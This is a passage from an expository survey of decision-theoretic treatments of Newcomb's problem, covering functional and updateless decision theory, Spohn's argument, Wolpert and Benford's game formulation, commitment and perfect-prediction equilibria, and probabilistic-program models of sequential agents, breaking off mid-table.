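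The modeller must also say which response the predictor forecasts. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box if it saw that the box was *empty*. The rule that made the original story inconsistent is then the best one, with an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990.

### Two readings of "changing my policy"

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, both players run the same source code, and each player's machine compiles it into a decision rule. Whether the agent's rule affects the copy's depends on what an intervention on the rule means. On the physical reading, the intervention changes only the compiled rule in this agent's machine. The source code is then a common cause of the two rules, and the intervention cuts the arrow from the code to the agent's rule. The probability that the copy cooperates is unchanged, so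 defecting is better.

On the logical reading, the intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it is compiled. The graph now has an arrow from the agent's rule to the copy's rule, so cooperating is better. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead draw influence in both directions, but they model the situation from one agent's point of view.

Choosing a rule instead of an act makes no difference here, because neither player observes anything before acting. Updateless CDT therefore defects, just as CDT does. FDT cooperates because it uses the logical reading.

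The same distinction can matter when there is a predictor. Updateless CDT one-boxes only if the predictor's mechanism physically depends on the rule the agent is choosing. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer studies an AI agent's original source code, and the agent then has a chance to modify itself. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and does so only if confident that the agent will pay. On a physical reading of dependence, the agent can't change the old code's behaviour by changing its rule now, so updateless CDT pays. On a logical reading, the old code and the agent follow the same reasoning, so the blackmailer would not have released the virus against an agent that refuses to pay.

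### The logical node

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper introduced this kind of node in "timeless decision diagrams". Yudkowsky extends causal networks to represent uncertainty about the outputs of abstract computations, and treats the agent's decision as one such output. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* outlines a procedure in which the agent conditions on what it knows about the starting point of its own computation and then intervenes on the output.

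In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein draw the graph for the copy's dilemma with a node for the algorithm and arrows from it to both players' moves. They also consider an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The opponent's move then needs two parents, the agent's algorithm and a random variable.

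Yudkowsky and Soares expressed the idea in a formula with the same form as CDT's, except that the agent intervenes on a node for FDT's output instead of on the physical act. The node represents what FDT outputs when it runs on the agent's own model of the world, so the model contains a node that refers to the model itself. This is harmless because the agent can represent an output without knowing its value, and a standard theorem of computability shows that a program can contain its own description.

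The formula requires a different graph for each kind of correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares assume the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and therefore which of two decision functions it runs. Intervening on either function leaves the probability p of having the lesion unchanged. An agent that doesn't know it is running the smoker's function values smoking $1,000p more than refraining, so it smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an agent who doesn't know its own desires is contrived, and recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

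### How an agent could learn a logical graph

The main objection to FDT is that nobody has said how to discover the effects of a logical intervention from observation or experiment. EDT can use records of similar agents, and CDT can use randomised trials, though trials for updateless CDT must assign rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues cannot describe a corresponding experiment for FDT, because an experimenter cannot make a fixed piece of code compile differently everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

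Soares and Fallenstein identify two obstacles. The modeller first has to find the agent's algorithm in a physical description of the world, even if someone has rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. The modeller then has to know how a change in the algorithm's output affects other algorithms, including some that correlate with it without referring to it. Both obstacles are easy to miss in the copy's dilemma, because the two players are identical by assumption. An alternative is to avoid the graph and search for proofs of what follows from the algorithm's output.

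Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An agent needs to answer only a narrow set of such questions, about how predictions would change if its own output changed. This makes it plausible that a method for answering them exists, but does not provide one.

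MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT instead. It conditions on the rule, so it needs only correlations between rules and outcomes, and it gives FDT's verdicts on all three problems in the table. It also avoids a costly mistake of ordinary EDT, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with another blackmail case. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and predicts the agent perfectly, sends a demand for $100 million in exactly two situations:

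- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

When the demand arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. An updateless EDT agent compares the rules of paying and refusing before any message arrives. A payer expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, and a refuser expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The updateless agent therefore refuses, and it doesn't need a logical graph to reach that decision.

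MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT, unlike EDT, intuitively refuses in this kind of case, but their formula does not clearly give that result. If the modeller sets the act to refusal and then conditions on the message having arrived, a scandal is certain, as it is for EDT. To refuse, the agent would have to estimate the chance of a scandal from the message before intervening.

Updateless EDT is a less reliable substitute for intervening on the rule in the toxoplasmosis problem. If infection works by changing the agent's rule, the rule is evidence of infection. Updateless EDT then abstains from petting the kitten, as EDT does, whereas intervening on the rule favours petting it. If infection affects only the agent's behaviour and not the rule, the rule is no evidence of infection, and updateless EDT pets the kitten. MacDermott and colleagues discount such disagreements because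 philosophers doubt that the smoking lesion is well defined. The graph shows that the story leaves open whether the hidden state influences the rule or only the act.

Updateless EDT also has practical limits. It needs data that includes agents' decision rules, but observing what an agent does reveals only part of its rule. An agent that is certain of its own rule also cannot condition on having a different one.

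### Spohn's argument that causal theorists should one-box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn derives one-boxing without logical nodes. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he separates the act from the decision, by which he means the state of belief and desire that leads to an intention. Most decision graphs use one node for both.

He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin makes people ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks the intention, and the payment does not depend on whether the person drinks. At noon the person has nothing left to gain from drinking, so someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

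Spohn draws two graphs. In the first, the person decides at noon, after the scan, so the decision cannot affect the scan and the best decision is not to drink. In the second, the person decides before midnight, and the decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. In that case, deciding to drink earns the person $10,000 but also leads to a few hours' illness. Spohn uses "being decided" to include refusing to reconsider.

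Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the decision causes both the act and the forecast, deciding to take one box has the better effects, and causal decision theory recommends it. This does not commit him to acting on every correlation. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says a person who wants to smoke should do so. If the desire itself caused cancer by some separate route, a rational person would try not to have the desire and would not smoke.

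To connect this with the usual graph, Spohn removes the decision node and adds an arrow between the forecast and the act to represent their correlation. His general method for removing a common cause draws the arrow from the earlier variable to the later one, here from the forecast to the act. But CDT requires him to cut every arrow into the act, which would delete the new arrow and restore two-boxing. He therefore stipulates that when the removed node is the decision, the arrow runs from the act to the forecast, against the order of time. He calls it a shadow arrow, meaning a trace of the common cause and not backward causation. The stipulation is reasonable if the decision really did cause the forecast, because the larger graph then already favours one-boxing.

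It is doubtful that the decision caused the forecast. Many people would first hear of the game when standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has made its forecast. For them, a graph that Spohn takes from Ellery Eells seems more accurate. In it, some earlier factor influences both the forecast and the later decision. An agent that knows its own decision then learns nothing more about the forecast from its act, so it should take both boxes. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

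The reply helps only an agent that is already committed to one-boxing. An agent that deliberates and finds no such commitment is in Eells's graph, where nothing it decides now can affect what the box contains. Spohn's argument therefore gives an uncommitted agent at the boxes no reason to leave the $1,000. It does give causal theorists a reason to become committed one-boxers before the predictor examines them, but they already accepted that they had one.

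Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn with discovering the idea behind the logical node independently of Yudkowsky. But Spohn's decision node represents a mental state that occurs at a particular time, so two copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms have two such nodes, and neither causes the other. Spohn's method therefore holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own decision, and the agent defects.

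## Stating Newcomb's problem as a game

A causal graph treats the predictor as part of the agent's surroundings. In a game the predictor is a second player, so the modeller has to say what each player controls and what each must take as given. Wolpert and Benford built their account of Newcomb's problem on this question, first in 2010 and then in a revised version in the journal Synthese in 2013. A player in their games selects a probability distribution instead of a single move. The procedure has four steps:

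1. Name the players and the variables. Here the players are the agent and the predictor, and the variables are the choice y and the forecast g.
2. Say which probability distribution each player controls.
3. Check that every combination of selections gives exactly one joint distribution over the variables.
4. Find the selection that maximises the agent's expected utility, given what the predictor selects.

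Ordinary games pass the third step automatically. In matching pennies, each player sets the chance that their own coin shows heads, and the coins are independent. If the players set chances of 0.3 and 0.6, two heads have probability 0.18, and the probabilities of the other three results follow the same way. Wolpert and Benford call such a game "proper". A game is "over-played" if some combination of selections fits no joint distribution, so the players are not free to choose independently. It is "under-played" if some combination fits several distributions, which leaves the expected payoffs undefined.

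### Fearful's game and Realist's game

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Fearful thinks the predictor controls how the forecast g depends on the choice y, so the predictor sets P(g | y) and the agent sets P(y). Realist thinks the agent can choose independently of a forecast that already exists, so the predictor sets P(g) and the agent sets a single probability of one-boxing that applies whatever the forecast was.

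Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box and q the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. With 99% accuracy in Fearful's game, the two games compare as follows:

| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sets | p | p, the same for both forecasts |
| Predictor sets | Accuracy for each choice (two numbers) | q (one number) |
| Expected payoff | $11,000 + $979,000p | $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p) |
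| Best choice | p = 1, one box | p = 0, both boxes |

Each game has a clear answer, and the agent maximises expected utility in both. Wolpert and Benford therefore deny that the expected-utility principle conflicts in the story with the dominance principle, which recommends an act that does better in every state. Dominance reasoning is sound in Realist's game but does not apply in Fearful's game, where the probabilities of the states change with the agent's selection.

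Wolpert and Benford also consider a variant in which the agent first picks which game to play. With a perfect predictor, Fearful's game pays $1,000,000 and Realist's pays $1,000 more than $1,000,000q, so the agent should pick Realist's game only if q exceeds 0.999. Otherwise it should pick Fearful's game and take one box. (They print "both boxes" for that last step, which contradicts their own analysis.)

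### Why the two games cannot be combined

The story seems to give the agent Realist's freedom and the predictor Fearful's accuracy. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, and that the agent sets its probability of one-boxing at 75%. The joint distribution has to be:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.7425 | 0.0075 | 0.75 |
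| Take both boxes | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.745 | 0.255 | 1 |

Given a forecast of one-boxing, the agent takes one box with probability 0.7425 / 0.745, or about 99.7%. Given a forecast of two-boxing, that probability is 0.0075 / 0.255, or about 2.9%. In Realist's game, both figures must be 75%.

The general proof uses the same table with accuracy α and a one-boxing probability of p. The choice is independent of the forecast only if the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing is the same in both columns:

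(1 − α)(1 − p) / (αp) = α(1 − p) / ((1 − α)p).

If p is neither 0 nor 1, this reduces to α² = (1 − α)², which holds only at α = 1/2. So if the predictor does better than chance, an agent that mixes its acts in any proportion cannot keep them independent of the forecast. Conversely, if the choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability q and about two-boxers with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot both be 99%.

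This part of the proof doesn't apply to an agent that is certain to take one box, or certain to take both, because a choice that never varies is independent of everything. But a different contradiction arises. At 99% accuracy, the probability of a one-box forecast is 0.99 if the agent is certain to take one box and 0.01 if it is certain to take both, whereas in Realist's game the predictor sets this probability and the agent can't change it.

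Wolpert and Benford also check the other ways of merging the games. Giving both players the options they have in either game produces the same contradictions. Giving the agent Fearful's options and the predictor Realist's produces Realist's game again. They conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until someone says which game the agent is playing.

### Accuracy and the order of events

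Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant because the two games are incompatible at any accuracy above one half, so assuming a perfect predictor adds nothing to the paradox. Accuracy still matters to someone playing Fearful's game, where one-boxing is better only if accuracy is above 50.05%. The payoffs are also irrelevant to the incompatibility, since the proof doesn't use a utility function.

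They also claim that the order of events makes no difference, because their equations contain no variable for time. The "prediction" could come after the choice, and the predictor could even make it by watching the player choose. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see what he does. Realist would have to believe that he can hide his choice completely, so that the predictor can only guess.

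This reversal makes Realist look foolish, but it also removes causal theorists' reason for taking both boxes. If the predictor fills the box after seeing the choice, the choice causes the contents, and CDT recommends one-boxing. CDT recommends two-boxing only when the contents are already settled. A formalism that doesn't distinguish these two situations omits the fact that causal theorists rely on.

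### Li and Zenker's correction

Zhanglyu Li and Frank Zenker revisited the proof in a Synthese article, *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*. According to its abstract, which the research centre ICFO reproduces in *New publication in Synthese*, the article offers "a crucial correction to their formal proof". Li and Zenker replace the table with an argument from the symmetry of independence. If the choice is independent of the forecast, then the forecast is independent of the choice. Two-boxers accept that the choice is independent of the forecast, while one-boxers, who believe the predictor is accurate, deny that the forecast is independent of the choice, so nobody can consistently hold both sets of assumptions.

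Their argument is shorter and avoids a small fault in the original. Wolpert and Benford's ratio divides by 1 − α, which is zero for the perfect predictor they start with. Multiplying out the fractions also repairs this. But Li and Zenker infer from the predictor's accuracy that the forecast must depend statistically on the choice. That fails for an agent that is certain what it will do, a case Wolpert and Benford's proof allows for. Neither repair changes the main result.

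Li and Zenker agree with the diagnosis. They hold that the dilemma is only apparent, because the original story lacks causal information and supplying it yields a single rational choice.

### Whether the ambiguity dissolves the problem

The story as usually told fits neither game very well, and showing that the two games are incompatible does not show which one it describes. In the story, the predictor is 99% accurate about people who take one box and about people who take both, which is impossible in Realist's game. The predictor also acts first, but Wolpert and Benford admit that an ordinary game with Fearful's structure would need the agent to move first and the predictor to observe the move.

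Realist is also a poor representative of causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist needs to assume only that her choice does not causally affect the forecast, so she can accept every number in the 99% table, including the correlation between choice and forecast, and still take both boxes.

Both of Wolpert and Benford's nets contain only the choice and the forecast, so neither includes a common cause, such as the predisposition in the causal graphs above. Suppose we add one: 75% of agents are predisposed to take one box, all agents act on their predisposition, and the predictor reads it with 99% accuracy. The resulting net produces the joint distribution in the table. EDT's values are the same as before, so it recommends one box. CDT uses the overall 74.5% chance that the box is full, which makes one-boxing worth $745,000 and two-boxing $746,000, so it recommends two boxes. Because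 the theories give different recommendations for one fully specified net, ambiguity between two nets cannot be the whole source of the dispute.

Wolpert and Benford could answer that the larger net still doesn't specify what the agent controls. The payoffs are those of Fearful's game if the agent sets its predisposition, and those of Realist's if it sets only the act, with the predisposition held fixed. That is a good reason to include the second step of their procedure in any statement of the problem. But people who disagree about Newcomb's problem will disagree about how to fill in that step, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one answer.

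Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing by arguing that a rational person's intentions are coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already left. They treat a decision as an extended process whose coherence with the player's earlier states of mind ties the choice to the forecast. On this view, someone who plans to take one box and then grabs both at the last moment has not made one coherent decision.

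The answer may also depend on what the player thinks the predictor knows. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a player who believes that the predictor applies Bayes' rule to all of the player's data and possibly more. He proves that whether one-boxing is best depends on the player's prior beliefs about that additional data, which are not specified by saying only that the predictor is very accurate.

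### Letting the predictor respond to a commitment

If the agent commits itself first and the predictor then fills the boxes, one-boxing is plainly better. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, builds a game that contains both this case and the usual one, with the agent's uncertainty about which it is in as an explicit number. The game has three stages:

1. The predictor puts either $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque box.
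2. Without seeing the contents, the agent chooses one box or both. It believes that with probability p the predictor will be able to observe this choice and change the contents.
3. If the predictor can respond, it does so. Otherwise the original contents stay.

The predictor's only goal is to predict correctly. Weber solves the game backwards, starting from the third stage. There, a predictor that can respond fills the box for a one-boxer and empties it for a two-boxer. It also empties the box for anyone who randomises, so randomising is never the agent's best option. At the second stage, let x be the amount the predictor first put in the box, and p the probability the agent assigns to the predictor being able to respond. One-boxing is worth (1 − p)x + $1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth (1 − p)x + $1,000. The (1 − p)x terms cancel, so the agent takes one box if p is at least 0.001. At the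 first stage, the predictor works out the agent's choice from the agent's belief and fills the box or leaves it empty to match.

| Agent's belief p | Original contents | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | $0 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $991,000 |

Wolpert and Benford take the predictor's accuracy as an input to their games, but here it follows from how the game is played. In equilibrium the predictor is always right, even if it can never respond to the agent's choice, because it knows the agent's belief and can solve the game. A flawless record is therefore no evidence that the predictor can respond to a choice. If the predictor does not know the agent's belief, and beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can fill every box and still be right 99.9% of the time.

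Weber's result needs adjusting for agents who like risk. Suppose an agent's utility is the square of the money it receives, and it believes that p = 0.001. If the box starts empty, the agent takes one box, hoping that the predictor will respond. If the box starts full, it takes both, gambling that the predictor won't. Either way, the original contents don't match the agent's choice. Weber shows that for beliefs in an intermediate range (here between about 0.0001% and 0.2%), no equilibrium in unrandomised moves gives perfect prediction unless the predictor makes an empty threat. This problem does not arise for agents who are neutral or averse to risk.

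A defender of two-boxing can reply that the story rules out a response because the predictor has already finished. Then p is zero and, by Weber's own formula, taking both boxes is better. A 0.1% doubt about whether the predictor has finished is enough to change the answer, and this is about the threshold found earlier by averaging over causal graphs. But Weber has not shown that an agent with no such doubt should take one box.

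Economists know the commitment version from monetary policy. Weber cites an example by John Broome in which a government decides whether to expand the money supply and the public tries to foresee its decision:

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Do not expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Expand | More employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

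Expanding is better for the government in each column, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's table. A public that understands this expects expansion, so the government ends up with inflation. If it could bind itself beforehand not to expand, it would get the second-best result. Nobody disputes that commitment helps in this game, but the government will want to break its promise once people believe it.

### Perfect prediction equilibrium

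The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed extending the one-boxer's reasoning to games in which each player predicts the others. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) developed this idea for games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. They explain the reasoning with two economic models of competition. Each firm in Cournot's model takes its rival's output as fixed, while in Stackelberg's one firm moves first and allows for its rival's reaction. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy describe their own players as being in "a Stackelberg competition with the past", because the players treat earlier moves as reactions to an anticipated later move.

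Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, gives a small example. Peter, a baker, decides whether to hand Mary a loaf. If he does, she decides whether to pay. With the payoffs that Fourny and colleagues use for the same game, the outcomes are:

| | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| No loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Loaf, Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Loaf, Mary does not pay | −1 | 2 |

The standard method starts from the last move. Once Mary has the loaf, keeping her money gives her 2 instead of 1, so she would not pay. Peter foresees this and keeps the loaf, and both get 0.

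Perfect prediction starts from the first move and asks which outcomes could survive being foreseen:

1. Suppose that everyone foresees "loaf, no payment". Peter would get −1, and he can secure 0 by keeping the loaf, so he keeps it. The forecast defeats itself, and the players discard that outcome.
2. Peter now compares the outcomes that remain. Keeping the loaf gives him 0 and handing it over gives him 1, so he hands it over.
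3. The only remaining outcome after that move is payment, so Mary pays.

Fourny and colleagues prove that, in the games they consider, this process always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players. Their result requires Mary to believe that if she were not going to pay, Peter would have foreseen it. Her payment need not cause his earlier generosity.

The argument is weakest once Mary is holding the loaf, because nothing stops her from leaving without paying, which is the outcome the players discarded as impossible. Fourny answers that Mary sees no consistent course of events in which Peter hands over the loaf and she does not pay. That is true if Peter's foresight is perfect. If he is merely trusting, she ends up with one unit less because of her belief. Fourny also points out that many customers pay when nobody could make them, as the theory predicts,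 but conscience and concern for reputation would explain this equally well.

The method doesn't include an error rate, so representing a predictor that is right 99% of the time requires a different approach, such as comparing whole decision rules. If the payoffs are utilities and Peter forecasts Mary's rule with 99% accuracy, a rule of paying is worth 0.99 to her and a rule of not paying is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Paying remains the better rule as long as his accuracy is above two thirds.

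*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) gives a related method for players who move at the same time. The method repeatedly removes outcomes that give some player less than that player could guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, defecting guarantees at least 1, so the method removes the two outcomes in which one player gets 0. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2, so the method then removes mutual defection, leaving only mutual cooperation. The players need not be copies of each other, but they must predict each other correctly whatever either of them does. Some games have no equilibrium of this kind. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021) describes an extension to games in which players see only some of the earlier moves.

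The same choice of assumptions arises in recent, more practical work on algorithms. *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (2024) studies agents who pledge money over several stages and can each predict perfectly how much the others will pledge in total. It calls this game theory with "Newcomb-like players", since the others may foresee what an agent will do and act on that, as Newcomb's predictor does. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025), which analyses a version of the problem of whether to rent or buy skis, acknowledges that its results implicitly assume causal decision theory and leaves the alternatives open. A designer who gives agents forecasts of one another therefore has to decide whether an agent should hold those forecasts fixed while it considers a different move.

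Neal lets the player in Newcomb's problem also bet on whether the predictor is right. He looks for equilibria in the player's probabilities for its own acts, where every option to which the player gives a nonzero probability has the same causal expected utility. Some equilibria are unstable, so a slight change in the probabilities leads the player further away from them. Taking one box and betting on the predictor is a stable equilibrium and has the highest causal expected utility of all the equilibria. But Neal doubts that a predictor could simulate such a player almost perfectly, because unstable deliberation might magnify even a tiny error in the simulation.

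## Stating problems for an agent that acts more than once

A modeller can also state a decision problem as a short program that generates one possible course of events each time it runs. This form is especially useful for an agent that acts repeatedly, because a loop can take the place of a very large graph. For the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the program has three steps:

```
box    ← full or empty, with probability 0.5 each
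choice ← if the box is full:  one box with probability 0.99, both with 0.01
         if the box is empty: one box with probability 0.01, both with 0.99
return the payoff for this box and this choice
```

To evaluate one-boxing, EDT averages the payoffs from only the runs in which the agent took one box. CDT replaces the second line with "choice ← one box" and averages the payoffs from all the runs. Applying each method to two-boxing as well gives averages that match the values from the causal graph. For EDT, the averages are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. For CDT, they are $500,000 and $501,000.

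The result of discarding runs depends only on how often each combination occurs, but the result of overwriting a line also depends on the order of the program. If the program samples the choice first and then sets the box's contents to match, overwriting the choice changes the contents. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as it does in a graph with an arrow from choice to prediction. The lines therefore have to follow the causal order of the story.

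### Decision theories in published programs

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) gives a Haskell program for Newcomb's problem. The program implements EDT by sampling the act and the prediction independently, discarding the runs in which they differ, and then keeping only the runs with the act under evaluation. The paper leaves interventions, and therefore CDT, to later work.

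*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) turns the approach into a small language with an OBSERVE statement that discards runs. In its version of the problem, one box always holds $1 and the other holds either $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, one-boxing is worth $8 and two-boxing is worth $3.

Overwriting the choice in this program leaves the values at $8 and $3, not CDT's $5 and $6, because the correlation comes from an OBSERVE statement further down. That statement discards most runs with a wrong prediction, whatever the choice line contains. To get CDT's values, the modeller has to apply the OBSERVE statement first, note that the box is full in half of the surviving runs, and only then set the choice. It is simpler to write the program in causal order from the start.

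Leike and Everitt published Python code for both the evidential and the causal theory. Their two functions for a single choice are almost identical, but only the evidential one weights each hidden state by the probability of the act in that state. Robert Ness's textbook *Causal AI* (Manning, January 2025) also treats decisions as interventions and includes a causal model of Newcomb's problem.

Programs that model planning often condition on success instead of on an act. In *Social Cognition*, an online tutorial for the language WebPPL, an agent samples an act, keeps the runs in which it reaches its goal, and checks which act it took in them. This can differ from EDT, which conditions on each act and compares the average payoffs. If the goal in Newcomb's problem is to get at least $1,000,000, 99% of the successful runs are one-boxing runs. If the goal is the best possible payoff, $1,001,000,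 all of them are two-boxing runs, although two-boxers average only $11,000.

### Adding a loop

Everitt and colleagues extend the one-shot model to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. As a program, their model is:

```
s ← hidden state
for t = 1 to m:
    a_t ← act, given s and the history so far
    e_t ← percept, given s, the history so far and a_t
return u(e_1) + … + u(e_m)
```

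A percept is whatever the agent observes after an act, and u is the utility that comes with it. The history consists of all earlier acts and percepts. The number m is the agent's lifetime, after which it no longer cares what happens. The environment model μ gives the probability of every possible run:

μ(s, a_1, e_1, …, a_m, e_m) = μ(s) × the product over t of μ(a_t | s, h_t) μ(e_t | s, h_t, a_t),

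where h_t is the history before step t. The model includes probabilities for the agent's own acts and must give each of them a positive probability.

The agent's policy π is deterministic, mapping each history to one act, but the agent's acts are uncertain under μ. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because μ represents what the agent believes while planning, not the process that produces its behaviour.

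An agent that plans several steps ahead may later abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. A policy is time-consistent if, after every history, the act it prescribes has the highest value, assuming the agent follows the policy from then on. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can be time-inconsistent, because at each step it considers a reward that it previously ignored. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the agent's lifetime in advance and working backwards from the last step.

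### Three value functions

The value of taking act a after history h has the same form in each of their theories:

V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy after percept e, and all values are zero once the lifetime is over. The theories differ in the probability P(e) that they assign to the next percept:

- Action-evidential: P(e) = μ(e | h, a). Among the runs with history h, keep those in which the next act is a.
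- Policy-evidential: P(e) = μ(e | h, π). Keep only the runs in which the next act and all later acts are the ones that π prescribes.
- Causal: P(e) = μ(e | h, do(a)). Keep all runs with history h, but overwrite the next act with a.

Writing out the hidden state shows where the differences arise:

- Action-evidential: Σ_s μ(s | h, a) μ(e | s, h, a)
- Policy-evidential: Σ_s μ(s | h, π) μ(e | s, h, π)
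- Causal: Σ_s μ(s | h) μ(e | s, h, a)

As in the one-shot case, the action-evidential and causal values are equal if there is only one possible hidden state. The policy-evidential value can still differ, because an act is evidence about the percept that came before it. Suppose the probability of rain is 50%, and in the model the agent goes out 90% of the time when it is dry and 10% of the time when it rains. Rain then occurs in only 10% of the runs in which the agent goes out, so a policy of going out whatever the weather lowers the policy-evidential probability of rain from 50% to 10%.

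This seems to give the agent a reason to choose strange policies to make bad weather unlikely. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such policies are not time-consistent. Once it is raining, the improbable act is usually not the best one, so the agent would not do it. The reply does not cover cases where the improbable act is also the best.

### Why CDT does not split in two

One could also define a policy-causal theory, which intervenes on all the remaining acts at once. Everitt and colleagues' Proposition 7 shows that such a theory would assign the next percept the same probability as intervening on the next act alone.

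The proof uses the product formula. Intervening on the remaining acts deletes their factors μ(a_i | s, h_i), so the probability of the remaining percepts given the hidden state is the product of the factors μ(e_i | s, h_i, a_i). The probability of the next percept given the hidden state is the sum of this product over all later percepts. Summing over the last percept first removes its factor, because its probabilities sum to 1 whatever came before it. The earlier factors disappear in the same way, back to step t + 1. This leaves only μ(e_t | s, h, a), weighted by μ(s | h).

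When we condition on the policy, the factors for the agent's acts do not cancel, because they vary with the hidden state and the percepts. Anyone applying EDT must therefore specify whether the evidence is the agent's next act or its whole remaining policy.

Proposition 7 concerns only the next percept, and the causal value function has a problem at later steps. When the recursion moves to the next step, the act the agent is still considering becomes part of the history, which all three theories treat as evidence about the hidden state. Suppose the agent chooses its boxes at step 1 but receives the money at step 2. The causal formula then uses μ(full | one box) = 0.99 to calculate the payment. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the causal agent takes one box only because the payment comes later. This problem does not appear in the three examples below, because in each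 of them the first act is equally likely in every hidden state.

A causal theorist could repair the formula by intervening on the whole policy and keeping the weights μ(s | h) from the time of planning. But this can make the agent inconsistent. Suppose that after choosing, it can accept a bet that pays $100 if the box is empty and costs $200 if it is full. Beforehand, it thinks the box is as likely full as empty, so the bet has an expected value of −$50 and the agent plans to refuse it. After taking both boxes, it treats its act as evidence and thinks the box is 99% likely to be empty. The bet's expected value is now $97, so the agent accepts it.

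### Newcomb's problem with the option to look

In this example, the agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box and then chooses one box or both. Looking is free. The values of the six policies, in dollars, are:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
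| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Do not look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Do not look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The two evidential theories give different probabilities of finding the million when the agent looks and then takes one box. The action-evidential agent expects to find it half the time, because choosing to look is no evidence about the contents. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on the fact that it will later take one box, so it expects to find the million 99% of the time.

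This plan ties for the highest policy-evidential value, but it is not time-consistent, because an evidential agent takes both boxes once it has seen the contents, as EDT does when the boxes are transparent. Looking therefore leads to two-boxing, which is worth only $501,000 on the action-evidential calculation and $11,000 on the policy-evidential one. Taking one box without looking is the only best policy that either evidential agent would carry out. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing the contents, and the policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

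The problem still differs from the transparent-box version, in which, as MacDermott and colleagues state it, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million. Here, the agent's actual choice matches the contents 99% of the time, whether or not the agent has looked. An agent that looks and takes one box only when the million is missing would again falsify every forecast, but this causes no contradiction in the model, where such behaviour counts as a 1% accident in each hidden state. The $500,500 figure for this policy therefore reflects only the agent's beliefs.

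Di Lavore and Román report that EDT takes one box even when both boxes are transparent, contrary to the verdict in MacDermott and colleagues' table. The two verdicts concern different questions, because Di Lavore and Román's formula conditions on the agent's act but not on what the agent sees, and so evaluates one-boxing as if the agent had not yet looked.

### Newcomb's problem with a contract

Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Both evidential theories give the same values, in dollars:

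| Policy | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
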